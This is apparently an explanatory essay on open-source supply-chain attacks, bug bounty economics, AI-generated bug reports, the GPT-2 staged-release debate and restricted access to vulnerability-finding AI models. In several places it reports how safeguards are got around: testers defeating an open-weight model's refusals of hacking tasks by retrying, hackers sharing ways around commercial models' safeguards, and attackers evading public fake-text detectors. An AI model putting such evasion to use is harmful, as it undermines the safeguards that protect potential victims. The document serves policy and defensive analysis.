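Some of the worst recent attacks on open source relied on stolen accounts rather than flaws in code. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces that their tools download automatically from online registries. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It stole the login details of programmers who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of those programmers' own packages. A similar attack, Miasma, followed in June 2026. The Atlantic Council distinguishes both from ordinary vulnerabilities because the attackers targeted maintainers' accounts and the system for releasing updates.

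Even a package with flawless source code can therefore have a malicious new version the next day. Makers of closed software are also exposed, because they download the same packages. In April 2026, an attack that investigators linked to North Korea targeted the package Axios and affected a developer tool at OpenAI. The attackers might have been able to misuse the certificate that Mac computers use to verify that a program comes from OpenAI.

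Finding more vulnerabilities does not stop attackers from publishing malicious releases. Maintainers need better protection for their accounts, and registries need to check who is publishing a new version. Users can also wait before installing it. Waiting a week gives other people time to notice a malicious release, as Freund did with xz, but it also delays genuine security fixes, which attackers may be able to turn into exploits within hours.

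## Do bug bounties improve security?

Google pays to run OSS-Fuzz whether or not it finds a flaw. A company with a bug bounty pays outsiders only for valid reports, so people who search and find nothing aren't paid for their time. The company's staff still have to read the invalid reports, though.

### How a programme works

Suppose a bank invites outsiders to attack its payment service. Its rules begin with the scope, which lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use. Testers might be allowed to attack the login page but not to overload the servers or trick the staff. The bank also promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. The bank can give permission only for its own systems, so a tester who enters a supplier's network loses this protection.

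When a report arrives, the bank's staff check that the flaw is real and within the programme's scope. They also check that it is new to them, because a programme normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. They then rate its severity, fix it and pay the finder. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, which depend on how sensitive the affected product is and what an attacker could do with the flaw. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), reviewers adjust the reward based on the report's quality and how easy the flaw is to exploit. Most reports give the product teams nothing to fix. In 2023, Google paid 632 people in 68 countries.

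A bounty may not lead to disclosure, because the bank can require secrecy even after it has fixed the flaw. *Bug bounty program*, an online encyclopedia article, mentions critics who see some programmes as a way to stop researchers from publishing. Secrecy also removes the threat of publication, so the bank can delay the fix once it has paid the finder. The curl project takes the opposite approach. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, says in *curl security moves again* (2026) that he wants to publish every report, including the wrong ones, once his team has dealt with it.

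### Competing with exploit brokers

Someone who finds a serious flaw in a phone may be able to sell it to an exploit broker instead of reporting it for a bounty. Brokers buy zero-days and resell them, mostly to governments that want to break into people's devices. In April 2024, the broker Crowdfense published a price list that can be roughly compared with the largest bounties. Apple announced its current top reward in October 2025. The Google figures come from ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) and SecurityWeek (2026).

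| Target | Top bounty | Crowdfense's advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone | $1.5 million | Up to $5 million |
| Chrome browser | $250,000, plus a bonus of up to $250,000 for defeating one particular defence | Up to $3 million |

For these exploits, a researcher who cares only about money would probably prefer the broker. But both columns show advertised maximums, and nobody outside the trade knows how often brokers pay them. A broker may also pay in instalments that stop if the vendor fixes the flaw. The seller has to keep quiet and accept that the buyer may use the exploit against a journalist or a dissident. A bounty hunter can take credit for finding the flaw and see it fixed.

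The gap is also weak evidence about ordinary flaws, because brokers want complete, reliable exploits for popular products. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research by Luca Allodi, who found that underground markets paid about as much as legitimate bounties, or more, and were slow to add new exploits. A company can benefit from a bounty without outbidding every criminal. In the *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* model, a bounty helps by persuading some hackers who would otherwise attack to report flaws instead.

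### Bounties or staff?

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined about three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, an average of $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox, at a fixed $3,000 each. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched flaws listed in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's.

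The programmes cost $485 and $658 a day, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, while one member of a browser security team cost about $500 a day. For roughly the cost of one employee, Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases of Chrome, more than the 263 flaws its most successful employee found.

This comparison understates the cost of the bounties, because the daily costs include the rewards but not the pay of the staff who checked the reports. Employees also do work that no bounty pays for. An employee who redesigns a program so that it can't have a certain kind of memory error may do more good than one who finds 300 such errors. The low price also depends on many people working for very little. Most recipients had earned only one reward, and bug hunting rarely paid as well as a full-time job. Google and Mozilla each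 hired at least three of the most successful hunters.

Outsiders are more valuable if they find flaws that employees miss. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. Bounty hunters and internal teams found noticeably different kinds of flaw, which is a good reason to use both. But the kinds that attackers exploited differed from those that either group found. If bounty hunters mostly find flaws that attackers would not have used, a company can fix hundreds of them without preventing many attacks, and it should pay more for the kinds that attackers do use.

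A bounty can also discourage the people who already look after the code. *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions* examines the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid for reports of flaws in open-source projects. After the fund started, the projects' own contributors reported fewer bugs and suggested fewer improvements, so some of the flaws that outsiders found were probably not a net gain.

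### Why hunters move on

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme that received 12 valid reports in its first week would be expected to receive about four in its sixteenth.

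Each hunter also finds it harder to keep finding flaws in the same programme. Within one programme, the chance that a hunter reaches k flaws falls as k^(−1.85), while the total reward grows as k^1.40. Ten flaws therefore pay about 25 times as much as one, but a hunter is about 71 times less likely to find them, so the expected payoff is roughly a third of that for one flaw. Across all programmes, the same calculation gives an expected payoff about 1.5 times as high for ten flaws as for one, so it makes sense for hunters to take the easy flaws in one programme and then move to a new one.

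More hunters can make up for this. Doubling their number slightly more than doubled the number of flaws found, which fits Brady and colleagues' idea that each tester tries a program in a different way. Maillart and his co-authors therefore advised companies to keep recruiting new people and to draw hunters' attention to major changes in old programs.

They also found that each new programme launched in a month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme. In a later study, Sridhar and Ng (2021) also used HackerOne data, but *Journal 13*, a student's summary of the study, reports that new programmes did not reduce reports to others and that doubling the reward would bring only about 10% to 20% more reports. Ng worked for HackerOne, which gave the researchers access to private data but had an interest in showing that small companies could afford a bounty.

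### What does a higher reward buy?

Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Serena Wang's team compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, and used two Google programmes with unchanged rewards for comparison.

After Google raised its rewards, the total number of flaws reported rose by about 37%, but the monthly number varied so much that the higher rewards may not have caused the increase. There is stronger evidence that they increased reports of the most valuable flaws. Google received reports of three more flaws a month in its most sensitive products, and the number of exceptionally good reports rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. There was no similar rise in the other two programmes. Experienced hunters turned to more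 valuable flaws, and a few very productive newcomers joined.

These gains were expensive because Google also paid more for flaws it would have received anyway. Reports of high or critical severity rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, while the average reward for them rose from about $2,300 to $7,600. Google's monthly bill for these flaws grew from about $23,000 to $116,000, an increase of about $17,000 for each additional flaw. That is small compared with the damage a serious break-in at Google could do. But if the new hunters had left other companies' programmes, those companies may have become less safe.

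None of these studies measured whether users suffered fewer attacks, though *Does the Outsider Help?* found that data breaches increased after companies adopted a bounty, except at very risk-averse companies. The paper suggests that bounties attract malicious hackers as well as honest ones. However, a company that expects trouble may be more likely to start a bounty, and one that looks harder for flaws may also discover more breaches. The evidence that bounties find flaws is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevent break-ins.

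### Cheap reports, expensive checks

Suppose Lantern offers $1,000 for each valid report. It receives 20 reports a month, four of them valid, and its maintainer spends three hours checking every report, valid or not. That is 60 hours of checking a month, or 15 hours for each valid report.

People then start using AI to write reports, and 180 more arrive each month, of which only two are valid. The maintainer now needs 600 hours a month, more than three full-time jobs, and spends 100 hours for each real flaw. But each new report has about a 1.1% chance of earning $1,000, so it earns $11 on average. If it costs $1 to produce, the sender makes an average profit of $10.

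Three hours is a realistic figure for assessing a report. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that this could take hours or several days and usually involved several members of a seven-person team. Bad reports take longer to assess when they look credible. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes AI-written reports with invented evidence that seem convincing until a reviewer tries to reproduce the attack.

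### What happened at curl and Google

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. Stenberg stopped the bounty at the end of the month to remove the incentive to send "crap", according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). The project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, found GitHub's system unsuitable, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the payments.

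Reports fell sharply at first, then rose to more than one a day by May, as Willison noted. By then they were much better. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to its earlier level of about 15% to 16%, although people had used AI for nearly every report. We can't tell how much ending the bounty contributed to these changes, because the first drop came when curl changed websites and the improvement came as AI models got better. But curl's experience shows that people will send a well-known project many valid reports without being paid.

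That left the maintainers with too many good reports. They closed the reporting form for part of the summer and reopened it on 3 August. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and to use HackerOne only for more serious ones. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, and that anyone could help assess and document flaws reported publicly. For minor flaws, curl has in effect adopted full disclosure. The main danger is that a reporter may underestimate a serious flaw and publish it, so Stenberg lets people who are unsure report privately. curl's disclosure policy still rules out paying for reports.

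In March 2026, Google's bug bounty programme for open-source software began to require stronger proof for some reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in Google's open-source products. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reported Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the vast majority were not valid.

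The pause covers only new product reports, so it is narrower than some headlines suggest. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems that build and distribute its software) and is processing earlier reports. Its other bounties remain open. Google did not say when it would accept product reports again, but promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new submissions in 2026. Without its money, the Node.js project, which makes a system for running JavaScript on servers, could no longer pay for reports, according to InfoWorld.

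### Deposits, reputation, proof and patches

Other programmes have kept paying but changed their rules. Oyama and colleagues collected many of the examples below. Mozilla announced the test-case requirement in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026).

| Rule | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the deposit if a report is spam, but refunds it for an honest mistake | Some good researchers can't easily pay |
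| Reputation limit | Immunefi allows newcomers one report a day until they earn a reward | It can hold back skilled newcomers |
| Required proof | Mozilla pays only if the report includes a simple test that reproduces the flaw | Some real flaws are hard to demonstrate safely |
| Payment for patches | Google suggests its Patch Rewards Program as an alternative to the paused reports | Somebody still has to check the patch |

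A small deposit would work well in the Lantern example. If the maintainer keeps a $20 deposit for each invalid report, the sender of an AI-written report with a 1.1% chance of success loses about $10 on average. A careful researcher who is right one time in five still expects to gain $184, before counting the cost of the work. Cutting the reward to $500 would be worse, because the careless sender would still make a profit while the careful researcher's expected reward would fall by half. However, researchers may stay away if they suspect that a company will call an honest mistake spam and keep their deposit.

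Reputation limits range from mild to severe. Immunefi's limit hardly affects an expert who spends a week on one report, but it stops a newcomer from sending 50 in an afternoon. Node.js was much stricter before its payments ended, and blocked people with no record on HackerOne. That conflicts with Maillart's advice to recruit new hunters. A similar rule at Google might have shut out some of the productive newcomers attracted by its higher rewards.

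Requiring proof saves the most time when a computer can check it. If a report claims that a picture file crashes Lantern, the maintainer can test the file automatically and reject the report if Lantern doesn't crash. Requiring proof works less well when the only proof would be a real attack. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers wanted evidence that it could have obtained only by using the keys to break in, and they closed the reports without paying. Google paused its programme about six months after asking for better proof, which suggests that better proof may not be enough.

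All these rules make reporting harder for honest researchers but do not hinder attackers. Oyama and colleagues modelled what happens when some researchers give up as a result. In their main example, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to nine, and attackers find more of the severe flaws first. The vendor's total costs rise by 9% if checking reports costs nothing, but fall by 6% if checking is fairly costly. The more a vendor would lose from a break-in, the more costly checking must be before the rule saves the vendor money.

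The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the worthless reports that the rules are meant to stop, so it understates the benefit of a good filter. It still suggests comparing a rule's savings with the possible losses from flaws that go unreported. Suppose a new rule saves a company $50,000 a year in checking and rewards, but the company receives two fewer valid reports of severe flaws. Even if attackers exploit both flaws, the rule saves money as long as each break-in costs less than $25,000. If a break-in could cost millions, the two missing reports could cost the company far more than the rule saves. The company may miss this problem if it looks only at individual researchers' results, because those who remain face less competition and win more rewards each.

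Paying for patches addresses curl's later problem of too many valid reports better than requiring deposits or proof does. But if AI can write patches easily, projects could be flooded with bad patches instead of bad reports, and PatchBench's results suggest that many would stop the original crash without properly fixing the flaw. Google also pays people to extend OSV-SCALIBR, its open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in the components that programs use. Google's staff have to review each extension, but can then run it on many programs. Google (2026) says these contributions have already helped it find and fix leaked passwords and keys in its own systems.

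## Does the case for disclosure carry over to AI research?

When Ines reports a flaw in Lantern, the maintainer can repair it, but a researcher who finds a way to mass-produce convincing fake news has no equivalent person to tell, because no one is in charge of how people decide what to believe. Even so, AI researchers borrowed the language and arguments of computer security in 2019, when they disagreed about whether to publish a text-writing model called GPT-2.

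### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a given opening for several coherent paragraphs, although it usually took a few tries to get a good result. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam in bulk. As "an experiment in responsible disclosure", it published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

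OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing a larger one, and gave the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. Four outside research groups studied the models during the delay.

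OpenAI took the phrase from computer security, but its delay had a vaguer purpose than an embargo. An embargo gives developers time to release a patch, and no patch released in November could stop readers from believing a fake article. OpenAI also knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first.

Opinions differed on whether the delay was worthwhile. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI as a member, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment".

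A leak can end a staged release early, just as it can end an embargo. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the parameters later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Why others published

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news and can also learn to detect it. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), they reported that people found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it, but they still decided to share the model.

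Zellers argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the model was too weak and too hard to direct to do much damage. A serious attacker could build a larger one anyway, he wrote, because the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. Defenders also needed the model for detecting fake articles and for threat modelling, the study of what attackers might do.

Zellers published the code and the smaller versions of the model, but at first gave the largest only to research teams that applied. More than 30 teams received it. He was unhappy with this arrangement because vetting took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules by itself. He wanted the whole field to agree on rules that would discourage people from releasing an attack without a defence. One possibility was for reviewers to examine a smaller version and vote on whether the authors should release the full one.

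Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, wanted to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Before OpenAI released the full model, they published their own version of the same size. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had no previous experience with language models and needed about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided.

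The Brown students' success shows that OpenAI could not keep its model scarce for long. It is weaker evidence of what attackers could have done if no one had published their work, because the students adapted Grover's published code, reused most of its settings, and followed OpenAI's own paper. Also, not everyone who can copy a model publishes it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to release a replica of GPT-2 too, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown students' work was useful to science. In 2023, people were still downloading their training data nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

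Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model called CTRL later that year, he accepted that they could be dangerous and gave this as a reason to publish. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* says that, as in "information security research", researchers need access to the tools to guard against misuse. Together, Socher's two arguments favour publishing a model whether or not it is dangerous, so they don't explain what he would withhold.

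### Who gains from a publication?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, thought AI researchers were borrowing conclusions about software flaws without checking whether the same conditions applied. Gokaslan, for example, told them that OpenAI's delay was too long because security researchers often wait only about a month. But a month makes sense for a software flaw because a vendor can often write a patch in that time. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) replaced Swire's "high" and "low" ratings with a list of factors that determine how much a publication helps each side.

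Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge even without publication. Publication gives attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. However, Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the excuse that another laboratory will soon publish the same result. If ten laboratories all reason this way, the result comes out even if every one of them would have preferred that nobody published it. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good question for a body that sets rules, but it is less helpful to a single researcher whose rivals haven't agreed to follow the same decision.

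The next factor is whether attackers can apply what they read. They have to notice the research, understand it, and get anything else they need, such as computing power or laboratory equipment. They may also be able to use defensive research, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

The same two factors apply to defenders, who gain little if they already had the knowledge or can't use it. Whether defenders can turn the knowledge into protection also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how much it costs to spread.

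Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a new method for fraud. Ten are experts who would discover it on their own, 150 could build it from a published paper, and the other 840 couldn't follow the paper. Publishing the paper gives the method to those 150, and publishing working code as well might add another 400. The ten experts gain almost nothing either way. Shevlane and Dafoe say that the people who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

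This weakens a common argument for publishing, which is that hostile governments could do the research themselves. They may be among the ten, but that doesn't show that the other 990 could. Large defenders may be among the experts too. Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it may learn little from a paper that would be very useful to a small gang.

### A software flaw, a virus and a voice

The table applies these factors to three cases: the flaw in Lantern, a research result about designing a dangerous virus, and a method for imitating voices. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss all three kinds of case but don't rate them factor by factor, so some entries are inferences from their argument.

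| Factor | Flaw in Lantern | Virus design | Voice imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Quite likely, because many people can search the code | Unlikely, except for a few expert groups | Likely for AI specialists, unlikely for ordinary fraudsters |
| Can attackers apply it? | Easily, once somebody publishes an exploit | Only with laboratory skills and equipment | Easily, if the researchers also publish a tool |
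| Do defenders learn something they can use? | Yes, they learn which lines to change | Sometimes, if it helps them prepare a treatment | They learn of the danger, and may be able to build a detector |
| Who will work on a solution? | The maintainer and other programmers | Medical researchers, possibly for years | Banks, phone companies and researchers, with nobody in charge |
| Does a good solution exist? | Yes, a two-line patch | For some viruses | Only partial ones |
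| What does it cost to spread? | Little, though some owners install it late | A lot, because people need treatment one by one | A lot, because people have to change how they trust a voice |

The case for publishing the flaw in Lantern is strong. It is weakest in the last row, because the school won't install the patch until the summer holidays. For the virus, the argument depends mainly on whether a treatment is possible. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be right if doctors could develop one in a reasonable time. But they point out that researchers still had no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, and without a remedy defenders can do little with what they learn. Publication would also give most attackers knowledge they would not have discovered themselves.

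With voice imitation, the main problem is spreading a solution. There is also no vendor whom publicity could shame into supplying one.

Knowledge that helps attackers does not always help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. A centrifuge blueprint would have helped a country build a nuclear bomb without helping anyone build better bunkers.

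They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than disclosure does in computer security. They did not count cases, so this is a judgement about the kinds of misuse they considered. Much AI research has no obvious use in an attack, and their conclusion does not apply to it.

### Habits that nobody can patch

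In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone and trick a company into sending them money. The attack worked because people identify one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a social vulnerability, and think that many misuses of AI will exploit similar habits, because AI systems can take the place of people in conversations, on social media and in online banking. Unlike replacing a faulty line of code, giving up trust in familiar voices would deprive people of something useful.

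Even warning the public can do harm. People who know that any article or voice might be fake may start to doubt the genuine ones. Learning of a danger is also little help to users who have no good options, which limits the argument by some advocates of openness that users should be told and decide for themselves. Schneier made that argument about customers with master-keyed locks.

Some social weaknesses are nevertheless easier to repair than this suggests. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that many misuses will have some technical, institutional or behavioural remedy. The company could have required its staff to call the chief executive back on a known number before making a large payment, without changing how anybody hears a voice. A company can impose such a rule in a day, but nobody can impose one on millions of families.

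The company could also have written that rule without the method for imitating voices. It only needed to know that someone could imitate them, which a convincing demonstration would have shown. Researchers can therefore often warn people without publishing the details that would help an attacker.

### How much can detectors do?

Advocates of release put much of their hope in detection. The largest Grover model could tell its own articles from human ones with about 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But a detector about a quarter of that size was only 80% accurate, and the smallest was 71%. This undermines one of Zellers's reasons for releasing Grover, because if serious attackers will build larger models, a detector based on Grover will be less reliable against them.

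Even 92% accuracy is too low for a website to remove articles automatically. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 articles, of which 100 are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 92% of each kind. It catches 92 machine-written articles but also flags 792 genuine ones, so about nine out of ten flagged articles are genuine.

Attackers can also adapt. If the detector is public, they can run every article through it and publish only those that pass. Zellers's team found that the articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Attackers can also retrain the generator. One of OpenAI's simpler detectors recognised GPT-2's text with about 84% accuracy, but this fell to 76% after the model was trained further to write Amazon reviews.

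Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a detector for fake voices may work in a laboratory but never protect anyone. It would have to monitor people's private calls and would need a lot of computing power, and it would sometimes flag a real chief executive's voice as fake.

However, a platform can catch someone who posts fake messages by detecting only a few of them. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and tested whether Grover could detect the output. Grover recognised only a small percentage of it, but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. If such a detector flags 10 or 20 of an account's 1,000 messages, the platform has good reason to investigate. It can also check when the account posts and how many other accounts share its internet address. These clues also help detect spam written by people, and platforms can use them without anyone publishing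 a text generator.

Defenders may not need the generator to build a detector either. Solaiman and colleagues got better results from a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, than from one based on a version of GPT-2 with similar capacity. The RoBERTa detector was about 95% accurate against the full GPT-2. Training it required samples of GPT-2's output, especially from the larger versions, but OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May, six months before it released the full model.

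A developer can thus give defenders much of what they need while withholding the generator. But Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. His view has some merit, because outsiders can't use samples alone to test what happens when an attacker retrains the model.

### Checking claims and sharing power

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse and left out other benefits of openness, such as faster science and the chance for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had examined some of these in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), mainly for future AI systems at least as capable as people. He expected more openness to do good in the near term, but had doubts about the period just before someone builds such a system.

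If every developer has the same algorithms and code, none will have much of a lead. Suppose the leader needs six months to make its system safe. With a year's lead, it can do this and still be ahead. If its rivals are only a month behind, it may be overtaken by one that skips the work. It may also lose a small lead by adding a safety measure that slows its system down.

More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will be careless, even if the risk from each is small. If, for illustration, each has an independent 2% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five competitors and 87% with 100.

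On the other hand, openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits and power of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom took the argument seriously but noted that if everyone has the same algorithms, whoever owns the most computers has the advantage, so openness about research may shift power to those who are already rich. A laboratory that shares its work now but plans to stop when the work becomes dangerous also can't reassure anyone that it will share the final result.

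Bostrom's best argument for openness is that outsiders are less likely to share developers' optimism about whether a system is safe. Developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about whether the system works, because they get less feedback about safety. But they can let outsiders check a safety claim without releasing the code to everyone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that the company would shut them out for reporting something unflattering.

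Bostrom therefore treated different kinds of openness separately. He thought developers should share safety methods, as long as this did not reveal too much else, and should generally be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Publishing what a system can do helps governments and the public prepare, though it may also encourage rivals to race. Publishing source code and algorithms most directly narrows the gap between competitors, but he thought this mattered less while very advanced AI was far off, because the information would spread anyway.

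### Did the feared harms appear?

OpenAI's staff watched public forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical knowledge, but no working tools for large-scale abuse. This is reassuring about amateurs but is much weaker evidence about governments and skilled criminals, who would not plan in public. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Most of the monitoring also took place before the full model was available, so it can't show whether delaying its release prevented any harm.

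Jack Clark, one of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, later reflected on how hard it is to judge when such risks will arrive and how severe they will be. According to Willison (2024), Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported OpenAI's original recommendation that governments monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

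Plausible machine-written text eventually became a serious nuisance, for example to the maintainers who had to check false bug reports. Bug bounty programmes introduced rules in response, none of which requires anyone to recognise such text. Recognising it would be of little use now that careful researchers also write their reports with AI.

This experience partly supports Shevlane and Dafoe. The remedies, such as deposits, were changes to social rules, and honest researchers bore part of the burden. But programmes did find remedies, and some introduced them within a few months. The bad reports also came from models much more capable than GPT-2. People could use these models through commercial services without reading a research paper, so it would be wrong to blame the reports on the publication of GPT-2. We also can't infer much from a flood of bad bug reports about disinformation or voice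 fraud, where a successful fake may never be discovered.

By 2026, some developers were publishing what their models could do but withholding the details an attacker would want. Anthropic did this with the flaws its Mythos models found, and Google did the same with those found by Big Sleep.

In both cases, the developers are withholding software flaws and can name the people who need time to fix them. OpenAI could not name such people for GPT-2. A company that keeps a research method secret for safety should be able to say who will use the delay and what they will have ready when it ends. Otherwise outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is protecting the public or its lead over competitors.

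## Should AI models that find vulnerabilities be open to everyone?

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before other companies built models as good. OpenAI restricts its best security models in a similar way. But Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. These models can also find vulnerabilities, though not yet as well as the restricted ones.

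### One flaw or a thousand

Attackers can learn about one flaw in Lantern from Ines's notice, which becomes less useful to them as website owners install the patch. But they can use a model that finds flaws to search every other program too, including those people write next year.

Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in programs already in use, and maintainers can fix 50 a month. If the developer publishes the model immediately, attackers can start looking for all 1,000. If only trusted defenders have it for the first six months, maintainers can fix 300, but 700 remain on the day of release. They could fix 600 before release by either doubling their pace or having a full year. Most of the danger comes from old code. In the long run the model may favour defenders, because programmers can use it to check new code before anyone installs it.

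A developer also can't revoke or update a model's weights after releasing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that this makes capable open-weight models hard to control, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company running a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse this. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by trying a few more times.

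Restrictions don't stop every criminal from using a model. Forescout, which sells security products, found hackers sharing ways around the safeguards of commercial models, and reported that Claude had been a favourite since mid-2025. But Anthropic can close a hacker's account or tighten a filter the next day.

### Who gets access?

The launch partners in Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. In its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

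OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a small pilot and grew in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. They could use a model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without the source code. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two levels of access since August. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

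| Programme | Who gets in | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | About 50 organisations at first, about 200 by June | Search their own and open-source code, test compiled programs, and try to break into their own systems |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Find flaws, review code, analyse malware, check patches and respond to attacks |
| Daybreak Red | Approved people and teams doing more advanced research | Develop exploits and test security on systems they have permission to attack |

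The two Daybreak levels differ greatly. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% for ordinary users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0% (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). A defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable may therefore get little help from Blue access.

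Anthropic chose its new partners in June mainly by how much harm an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That rule is a sensible way to ration access, but it leaves out a town's water company or the volunteer who maintains Lantern. Anthropic also declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check how it applied the rule. By then, organisations had been lobbying for access for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

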